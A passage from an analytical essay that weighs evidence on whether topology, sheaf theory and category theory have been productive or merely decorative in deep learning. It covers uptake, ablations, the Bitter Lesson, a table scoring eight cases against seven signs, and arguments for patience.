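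Bernárdez and colleagues also tested ordinary graph networks and topological ones on the same artificial graphs, because the two communities had "largely operated in parallel". The ordinary networks averaged 42% accuracy at finding groups of related nodes, and the topological ones averaged 43%. The ordinary networks' average error at counting triangles was 1.85 times that of the topological ones. This advantage is not surprising, because standard message passing provably can't count triangles, and a network that works on filled triangles usually gets them as part of its input. Several ordinary networks that receive extra information about the graph's structure also beat the topological average.

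Leading laboratories have given little public sign that they use topology, sheaves or category theory in their products. The position paper on categorical deep learning had several co-authors at Google DeepMind, so at least one laboratory has paid for research on the subject. But no leading laboratory seems to have credited any of the three formalisms with improving a model it released in 2025 or 2026. Laboratories keep many methods secret, so this is only weak evidence that the formalisms go unused.

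### Ayasdi

Topological data analysis has been tried commercially. Gunnar Carlsson, a topologist at Stanford, co-founded Ayasdi in 2008, and the company raised about $100 million from investors. It sold software to customers including hospitals and banks. Its best-known method, Mapper, sorts similar data points into overlapping clusters and links any two clusters that share points. The resulting picture may show, for example, a group of patients who branch off from the rest. SymphonyAI bought Ayasdi in 2019 and went on to sell software for detecting financial crime based on Ayasdi's technology.

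Ayasdi's customers were outside mathematics and paid for the product, so its sales are better evidence of uptake than any citation count. The sales are much weaker evidence about neural networks, because analysts used Mapper mainly to explore their data, which didn't require computing Betti numbers. Sales also depend on many things besides the method.

Ayasdi did make claims about neural networks. *Using topological data analysis to understand, build, and improve neural networks* (Carlsson, 2019), a tutorial at an industry conference, reported that topological methods roughly doubled the speed of training on handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers, training was about 3.5 times as fast until accuracy reached 80%, and 2.5 to 3 times as fast after that. Similar speed-ups on large networks would have saved a lot of money. Anyone with a graphics processor could have tested the method,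 yet nobody seems to use it for large-scale training. This suggests that the gains were specific to small networks or easy datasets.

### What people say about category theory

People rarely write down why they ignore a subject. One exception is the thread *around machine learning*, on a forum for category theorists, where Baez and ebigram (2021) discussed whether category theory was useful. ebigram, a machine learning practitioner, reported that colleagues met the idea with "derision if not downright hostility". This is one anonymous person's account of an unknown number of colleagues, so it can't show how common the attitude is.

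The category theorists' replies are more informative, because they had good reason to defend the subject. John Baez described the applications to machine learning as "research in progress" that would not yet persuade sceptics. When Baez asked whether anyone had done something practical with the theory of lenses, Jules Hedges, another category theorist, knew of nothing. Hedges wasn't sure what the benefit was, and thought the best case was that a common language might help people cope with the enormous literature. Hedges also said that category theorists were biased judges of whether their language made things clearer.

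The disagreement continued in a later exchange (Comfort and Baez, 2024), in which Cole Comfort argued that the overwhelming majority of category theory research would produce nothing of concrete value for a very long time. Baez answered that truly applied category theorists were already using it to develop AI systems, quantum technologies and software for modelling epidemics.

In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026), Quanta Magazine columnist Natalie Wolchover started out sceptical but found that applied category theory has "had some wins lately". More than 100 mathematicians now work on it, and they have an annual conference, a journal and an institute. Matteo Capucci, one of these mathematicians, still said it was "a bit true" that they are underdogs whom nobody likes. Clémentine Laurens, in the French magazine Epsiloon (2026), also found that many mathematicians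 speak of category theory in reserved or critical terms.

These formalisms have succeeded mostly outside deep learning. Baez and the epidemiological modeller Nate Osgood helped develop StockFlow, which lets specialists build separate parts of a disease model and join them together. Osgood teaches it to students, but other epidemiologists have not taken it up. Topos Institute's *Output* lists similar software for modelling chemical reactions, populations and other changing systems. ARIA, a British government agency, also pays category theorists to work on AI safety. They want to build formal models of systems such as power grids for an AI to practise on, which doesn't require understanding the AI's own network.

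Wolchover also asked why climate scientists don't use category theory. Their models already work well enough, and rebuilding them on new principles would take a lot of effort before it brought any benefit. Amar Hadzihasanovic, another category theorist, said this problem comes up everywhere. When category theorists tell modellers that rebuilding a model would improve it, the modellers ask how long that would take.

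### When low use is good evidence

Low use is better evidence of low value when people can easily try a method and see its benefits. An engineer can replace Adam with Muon by changing a few lines of code, and will soon see whether the loss falls faster. Carlsson's speed-ups would have been almost as easy to check. Sheaf networks also have public code and standard datasets, so if they were much better than ordinary graph networks, people outside the field would probably have noticed by now.

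Low use is much weaker evidence against category theory, because its benefits are supposed to come only after people have learned the language and rewritten their software. A company might sensibly refuse to do this even if everyone would gain from a common language in the long run. But this defence would be stronger if category theorists could show the benefit on one small project that didn't require anyone to start over.

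High use can also mislead, because citations can spread a result without the later experiment that explains it away. The Gradient's essay on mathematics in machine learning, by the mathematician Henry Kvinge, cites neural persistence as a reliable way to predict when to stop training. Girrbach's group had already shown that the variance of the weights works just as well in deep networks. The essay's statement is true, but a reader would naturally conclude that the topology was needed.

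### The Bitter Lesson and convolutional networks

The best-known argument for ignoring clever mathematics is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building human knowledge into programs helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. On this view, engineers are right to neglect a formalism that builds in structure by hand, because a larger network with more data will make it unnecessary.

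Rieck replied in *The Better Lesson?* that convolutional networks would have failed the same test. Yann LeCun described them in 1989, but they did not outperform established computer vision methods until 2012, after graphics processors had made large networks practical. A reviewer in the 1980s could have predicted that computers would get faster, but not that hardware so well suited to the calculations would appear. Rieck therefore thinks reviewers apply a double standard when they compare a new idea with methods that have had decades of engineering. He wants them to separate how well a method runs on today's hardware from how well it could scale in principle.

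This is a good reason not to reject an idea just because it is slow. But convolutional networks had a practical use long before 2012. LeCun's 1989 network read handwritten postcodes, and by the end of the 1990s a system based on its successors was reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. Better hardware later made convolutional networks useful more widely. The comparison with topological and sheaf networks would be closer if they also did some practical task better than any other method. We also remember convolutional networks because they succeeded. To estimate the chances of a neglected idea, we would need to know how many other ideas seemed unscalable in 1989 and really were.

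Sutton's essay is also more compatible with mathematical approaches than people usually assume. He lists convolution among the few assumptions that modern vision systems still make, so he doesn't object to all built-in structure. The work on atoms and molecules fits this reading fairly well, since built-in symmetry helps most there when data are scarce.

Rieck (2026), in *Have Graph — Will Lift?*, argues that geometry and topology now have a "foothold" in machine learning, but sees problems in the common practice of "lifting" ordinary graphs into complexes, for example by filling in every triangle. A graph can be lifted in many ways, and the best one depends on the task. Rieck compares fixed lifting rules, which a more general method may replace, to the handcrafted features in Sutton's essay. Lifting can also give a network more parameters, so the network may do better simply because it is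 larger. The ablations that would settle this are often missing, and Rieck wants researchers to report results for every choice of lifting, including none.

The comparison with handcrafted features applies even more directly to persistent homology. According to *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026), a large share of methods in topological machine learning still compute a barcode, turn it into a list of numbers and add the list to an otherwise standard model. Larger networks made this kind of step unnecessary in computer vision.

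### If mathematics explains afterwards

Kvinge accepts more of the Bitter Lesson than Rieck does. In The Gradient, he writes that carefully designed, mathematically principled architectures have brought only marginal improvements, while larger models and datasets have produced abilities that no theory predicted. He had expected architectures with built-in symmetry to perform better whenever the symmetries were complicated, and was surprised when AlphaFold 3 did without built-in symmetry. This is the background to his view that mathematics will increasingly explain results after the fact, as it often does in physics.

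If he is right, counting users will miss much of what mathematics contributes. An explanation can be valuable without appearing in anyone's software, because a researcher who understands training better may choose better experiments. Low use is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than against an optimiser. But it is also harder to tell when an explanation has failed than when an optimiser has, as is true of observational tools in general.

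### Credit for looking difficult

Difficult mathematics can also get more credit than it deserves. Lipton and Steinhardt used the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for this in 2018, and one of their examples was the paper that introduced the optimiser Adam. The paper included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, which are bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did little to support Adam's main use, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. The theorem may have made the paper look more serious, but Adam remained the standard optimiser because it worked.

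Kimmo Eriksson tested how irrelevant mathematics affects readers' judgments of research in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). Eriksson recruited 200 people online, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and rated the quality of the research. One abstract had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Of the participants with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, 62% gave the higher rating to the abstract with the equation, compared with 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science and technology.

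This is a modest effect from one small experiment, and rating an abstract is different from reviewing a whole paper. Machine learning reviewers know plenty of mathematics, so they may generally behave like the second group. But few of them know what a topos or a sheaf is, and when they read about one they may react more like a sociologist looking at an equation. Some will be impressed and others, like ebigram's colleagues, will be scornful, but neither reaction is much evidence of whether the mathematics is any good.

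### When theorems become cheap

A difficult proof is no longer reliable evidence that someone competent worked hard on it, because AI models now settle open conjectures. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. That result matters because mathematicians had wanted the answer for 80 years, but a new theorem about sheaves and neural networks often answers a question that nobody had asked before the paper appeared. The difficulty of the proof used to be one of the few reasons to take such a theorem seriously.

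Publishers are already struggling with the number of papers. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post their work, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its statement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". For its 2027 conference, ICLR has set a limit of 20 papers per author and one for anyone new. Reviewers for the topological challenge were also allowed to use an AI agent, which flagged the weakest entries on graph networks.

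The arXiv figures cover every subject, so they don't show that abstract papers about neural networks have multiplied. But they are a reason to trust paper counts less as a measure of uptake. If a formalism has twice as many papers in 2027 as in 2025, that may only mean that papers have become easier to write.

Cheap AI labour should also make low use more informative. If a model can translate a climate simulation or a training library into categorical form and modellers still don't use the result, it will be harder to blame the effort of switching. Effort will also be a weaker explanation for missing ablations, since an AI agent that can help write a paper about sheaf networks can also train the same network with every map fixed to the identity.

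## Signs that separate productive from decorative mathematics

Outside use takes years to appear, and a researcher deciding whether to learn sheaf theory can't wait that long. The successes and failures so far suggest seven signs to look for earlier, although each can mislead.

### Seven signs and where they mislead

A score from an abstract formalism should outperform the most easily computed statistic that carries the same information. Neural persistence does not do this in deep networks, where the variance of the weights is just as good for deciding when to stop training. But a formalism can still lead researchers to the method that replaces it. Benzing found FOOF, which takes less computation than K-FAC and usually performs better, by studying K-FAC.

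If the mathematics is productive, performance should drop when researchers replace the formal part with a trivial version and retrain. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues ran this test on sheaf networks by fixing every map to the identity. On one dataset, Film, the original sheaf network reached 36.35% in their runs, below its published 37.81%, and the identity version reached 36.61%. The result can depend on the amount of data. Convolution's built-in translation symmetry helped image networks only when training images were relatively scarce, so testing only on a very large dataset would have made convolution look decorative.

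The formalism should predict something that nobody knew and that could have turned out false. A correct prediction counts for much less if something simpler predicts the same thing. Shai and colleagues could draw their fractal before training the transformer, and it is hard to see what else would have led anyone to expect it. Several experiments agreed with the prediction from persistent homology dimension, but the learning rate could explain most of that agreement.

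Any theorem should contribute something new, and its assumptions should hold in trained networks. The theorems about equivariant layers meet this test because molecules have the symmetry they assume. μP is harder to judge because its theorem is about infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't fully account for the method's success, which depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as networks get wider. The category theory theorem about learners applies to almost every network, but engineers already had software that did the calculation.

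A description should also keep the information that the network uses. Neural persistence ignores the signs of the weights, so changing a weight from 2 to −2 doesn't affect the score, though it may change the network's output. Intrinsic dimension discards even more, yet it was a good guide to when training had finished, so a very crude summary may be enough if the only goal is to decide when to stop.

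Researchers must also be able to calculate the quantity for networks of realistic size. The exact natural gradient is far from meeting this requirement, but it led to approximations that engineers could use. Better hardware can also make a slow method practical, as it did with convolutional networks.

Finally, mathematics is more likely to be productive if outsiders use the result without its vocabulary. Engineers who use μP divide a learning rate by a network's width and can ignore the theory of infinite limits. Their use of it is better evidence than more people writing about functors, because the engineers have no stake in the mathematics. This sign can mislead, though. Almost everyone adopted Adam, which its inventors linked to the Fisher matrix, but the link is too weak to credit information geometry for it.

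### Eight cases

The table applies these signs to eight cases. When a case is a method, its rival is the simplest competing method. "No" includes cases where nobody has produced good evidence.

| Case | Beats a cheap rival | Needs its formal part | New prediction came true | Theorem applies | Keeps the needed information | Runs at realistic size | Outside users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
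| Neural persistence | No | No | Disputed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Persistent homology dimension | No | No | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Learned sheaf maps | No | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learners and lenses | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| K-FAC | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local learning coefficient | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
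| Equivariant potentials | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| μP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disputed entries have these reasons:

- Neural persistence did predict when to stop training, but the variance would have done so equally well.
- The correlation that persistent homology dimension predicted appeared in most of the experiments that varied learning rate and batch size, but failed in some of the others. The calculation is manageable for small image networks, but 5,000 recorded positions of a model with 7 billion weights would fill about 70 terabytes.
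- On Roman-Empire, it matters which edge gets which sheaf map. On the other datasets, identity maps or randomly assigned ones do about as well.
- The theory of lenses covers the training of Boolean circuits, but Wilson and Zanasi had already trained some. Its theorem holds for ordinary networks without changing how anyone trains them.
- K-FAC usually loses to FOOF, which drops one of its two tables, but was slightly ahead on autoencoders. It trains faster than gradient descent, as the theory led people to hope, but the exact method that it approximates does worse.
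- In one large model, the Fisher matrix could stand in for the local learning coefficient, except when the estimates ranged widely. One critic thinks the experiments don't need singularities. The theorem gave correct values for deep linear networks, but ordinary networks don't clearly meet its conditions.
- Equivariant potentials have a large advantage when data are scarce and sometimes none when data are plentiful. Designers keep them fast by leaving out the larger blocks.
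- The theorem behind μP covers only infinite width.

Almost all of these cases pass the test of realistic size, so it hardly separates them. The columns for the formal part and for new predictions separate them better, although K-FAC has outside users even though its entries in both columns are disputed.

### What someone could check in advance

Before running any experiments, a researcher can check what information a description discards, whether a theorem's assumptions are plausible, roughly how much computation a method needs, and whether a prediction could turn out to be wrong. The researcher can learn only later whether the prediction holds and whether people outside the field use the work.

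Small experiments in deep learning are quick and inexpensive, so researchers should be able to compare a method early on with a trivial version of it and with an alternative that takes less compute. In practice, finding the right alternative can take years, and for neural persistence it took five.

The table can't validate the signs, because the signs came from the same cases. There are 2,187 ways to fill a row of seven columns with three possible entries, so it is easy to find a pattern in eight rows. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares an explanation's fit to the data it was built on with training accuracy, and its success on new observations with test accuracy. The signs' fit to this table is comparable only to training accuracy.

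A proper test of these signs would need new cases. Researchers could take thirty formalisms proposed in 2026, fill in the first six columns for each, publish the entries, and count outside users in 2031. If the formalisms with more passes had no more outside users than the rest, people should stop using the signs.

### Published criteria

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) invented a deliberately silly explanation as an illustration. They rounded the weights of networks to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count, which requires no test labels, tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking. It did so mainly because 0 and 1 are not prime, so networks with small weights contain few primes and the count rises as the weights grow.

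A simple statistic can expose a weak explanation without providing a better one. Comparing the prime count with the average size of the weights would reveal the problem with the prime count, but Jeffares and van der Schaar add that weight size may not explain much either. Nor may the variance that does as well as neural persistence. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which they do not count as a measure of generalisation because experiments do not measure it.

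Jeffares and van der Schaar call accounts like the prime count narrow ad hoc hypotheses. They prefer broad explanatory theories, which improve our understanding of general topics such as optimisation or the effects of scale. Their checklist for researchers includes whether an explanation makes predictions beyond its original setting and whether the experiments control for confounders, so it overlaps with the signs above.

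They also want researchers to choose questions partly by their likely practical use, which the seven signs don't require. This counts against studying grokking for its own sake, because grokking rarely appears outside small artificial tasks. The topological and Fourier analyses of clock arithmetic would then be valuable only for what they teach us about other networks. They answer the objection that nobody can know in advance what will be useful by arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. I find this convincing for choosing next year's project, but less so for mathematics that may take decades to become useful.

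None of the seven signs gives credit for explaining many things at once, which is unfair to category theory. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, include scope among six marks of good science that they take from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A theory with scope has consequences beyond the observations it was designed to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to measure something similar. If E is an explanation, they define its co-explanation as

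log [ P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ].

Suppose that, under E, two fair coins always land the same way up. The probability of two heads is then 1/2, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is log₂ 2, or one bit. If the coins were independent under E, the ratio would be 1 and the co-explanation 0.

By this measure, a common language for two training methods unifies them only if learning something about one changes what we expect from the other. Belfiore and Bennequin's topos doesn't do this by itself, because we learn nothing new about one network from finding that the topos fits another.

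Some researchers treat the same problem as a matter of research taste, the ability to choose good problems. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah writes that taste develops slowly because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. Olah suggests watching what happens when other people try ideas you have had, and asking how your community's taste has recently been wrong.

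Adrià Garriga-Alonso spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning before concluding that it would never work. *Two rules for good research taste*, written afterwards, advises researchers to avoid directions that need a lot of mathematics and offer "promise" instead of impressive results, and to distrust effects that appear only in infinite limits. The second rule would have ruled out the research behind μP, and Garriga-Alonso concedes that the neural tangent kernel led to μP.

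Simon and colleagues more gently advise newcomers to value simplicity and insight over technical complexity, and warn that conference reviewers often do the opposite. They also want theorists to state clearly where their theories stop working, which would improve many papers on abstract formalisms.

### Explanations that don't trace causes

Most of these criteria apply to any kind of explanation. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) argues that topology provides a special kind, which can answer questions that tracing causes through a network cannot.

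One of Rabiza's examples comes from Olah's 2014 essay. The data are points on a line. One class lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and the other lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A tanh unit either preserves the order of the points or reverses it, so the first class stays in the middle. A network with one hidden unit can't separate the classes, because its final step can only divide the line at a single point. Two hidden units are enough, because one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to the middle class if only the first is on.

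The topological argument explains why every network with one hidden unit fails, whatever its weights and however long it trains, whereas tracing the calculation in a failed network would show only how that network went wrong. This advantage is the best part of Rabiza's case.

Rabiza's conclusion that n-dimensional datasets need n + 1 hidden units is too general. One unit can separate two clusters that lie side by side, so the rule needs a condition, such as one class surrounding the other. The one-dimensional argument needs only the order of the points. Topology becomes more useful in two dimensions, where a disc inside a ring has no simple order to preserve.

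Rabiza uses the philosopher Daniel Kostić's scheme to decide what counts as a topological explanation. The explanation has to identify a topological property and an empirical fact, show that the fact would have been different if the property had been different, and answer the question that someone asked. In the example of points on a line, mathematics guarantees that one hidden unit will fail. In most other cases, researchers have found only a correlation, and Rabiza accepts that these are "candidate explanations".

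Corneanu and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could estimate an image network's test accuracy without test data by looking for holes in the pattern of correlations between its units. Their errors were between 4.6% and 8.45%. The method could be useful, but the result doesn't show that changing the holes would change the accuracy.

Rickard Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson came closer in 2019. They found that the small filters in the first layer of image networks form a loop, because they detect edges at every angle. They then fixed a network's first-layer filters to an ideal version of this loop and trained the rest of the network on handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers, this network was much more accurate than networks with random or learned filters. Rabiza notes that this shows the benefit of adding the loop, but not the effect of removing one that a network has already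 learned.

A further problem is that the hand-made filters are edge detectors as well as points on a loop. Researchers could separate these properties by rearranging the pixels of every filter in the same way. The distances between filters would not change, so persistent homology would give the same barcode, but the filters would no longer detect edges. If their advantage disappeared, which seems likely, the loop alone would not explain it.

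Rabiza acknowledges that changing a topological property usually changes other things too. A convincing case that topology explains a behaviour would therefore need pairs of networks with the same topology but different geometry, and pairs with different topology but similar geometry. The behaviour should be the same within the first kind of pair and differ within the second.

Rabiza also argues that large networks may have too many interacting parts for anyone to analyze piece by piece, which would make explanations in terms of global properties more attractive. This may turn out to be right, but so far researchers have learned more about large language models by tracing features and circuits than by counting topological holes.

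### The case for patience

All these tests favour mathematics that produces results early. Spencer Becker-Kahn's *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* (2023), a forum post, makes a good case for waiting. Mathematicians in deep learning often add rigour to something engineers have already seen. Becker-Kahn thinks that in the best applied mathematics, mathematicians instead choose abstractions partly by taste, develop them without knowing where they will lead, and later get insights and predictions from them.

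Becker-Kahn's main analogy is algebraic topology, which began with simple ideas, such as the idea that a space can contain a sphere without containing the ball inside it. Making these ideas precise was slow and required dull details, such as defining the boundary of a triangle. The matrices used to calculate Betti numbers record these boundaries. Once the theory existed, mathematicians had tools for studying shapes that nobody had seen before. Becker-Kahn thinks reliable methods for interpreting large models may need a theory of similar depth, which would probably take experienced researchers many years to develop.

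The post also raises the doubt that its argument may not carry over from physics, where mathematics may work so well because of something special about nature that trained networks may not share. One commenter replied that networks are physical systems like any other, which is true, but a physical system can still be too messy for a compact theory. Another commenter knew of no rigorous theory of deep learning that had produced significant practical results. μP was already a counterexample, although the calculation behind it is much simpler than algebraic topology.

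We also know only in hindsight that algebraic topology succeeded. More importantly, the analogy is a better argument for new mathematics designed for neural networks than for the four formalisms. Researchers have applied persistent homology to networks for about a decade with modest results, and they can't attribute this to a young theory because the underlying theory was already mature.

A broader reason to be patient is that, as Simon and colleagues point out, major sciences usually took decades to develop, and engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most predictions about deep learning hold only in closely related settings. By contrast, the same theory of gravity covers falling objects and the Moon. If we required such broad predictions now, we would have to reject almost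 all theories of deep learning, including the ones engineers use.

Some theories also organise knowledge long before they predict anything. Carl Linnaeus classified plants and animals more than a century before Charles Darwin explained why they fall into groups, but botanists could use Linnaeus's system immediately to name and identify plants. Category theory could play a similar role by showing which network designs are related, though waiting for it to make predictions is easier to justify if it already saves someone work.

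Becker-Kahn's argument also assumed that proofs take much longer to develop than new engineering practices do. AI models can now prove difficult theorems quickly, so we should be able to judge a promising theory sooner, unless the slow part is finding the right definitions.
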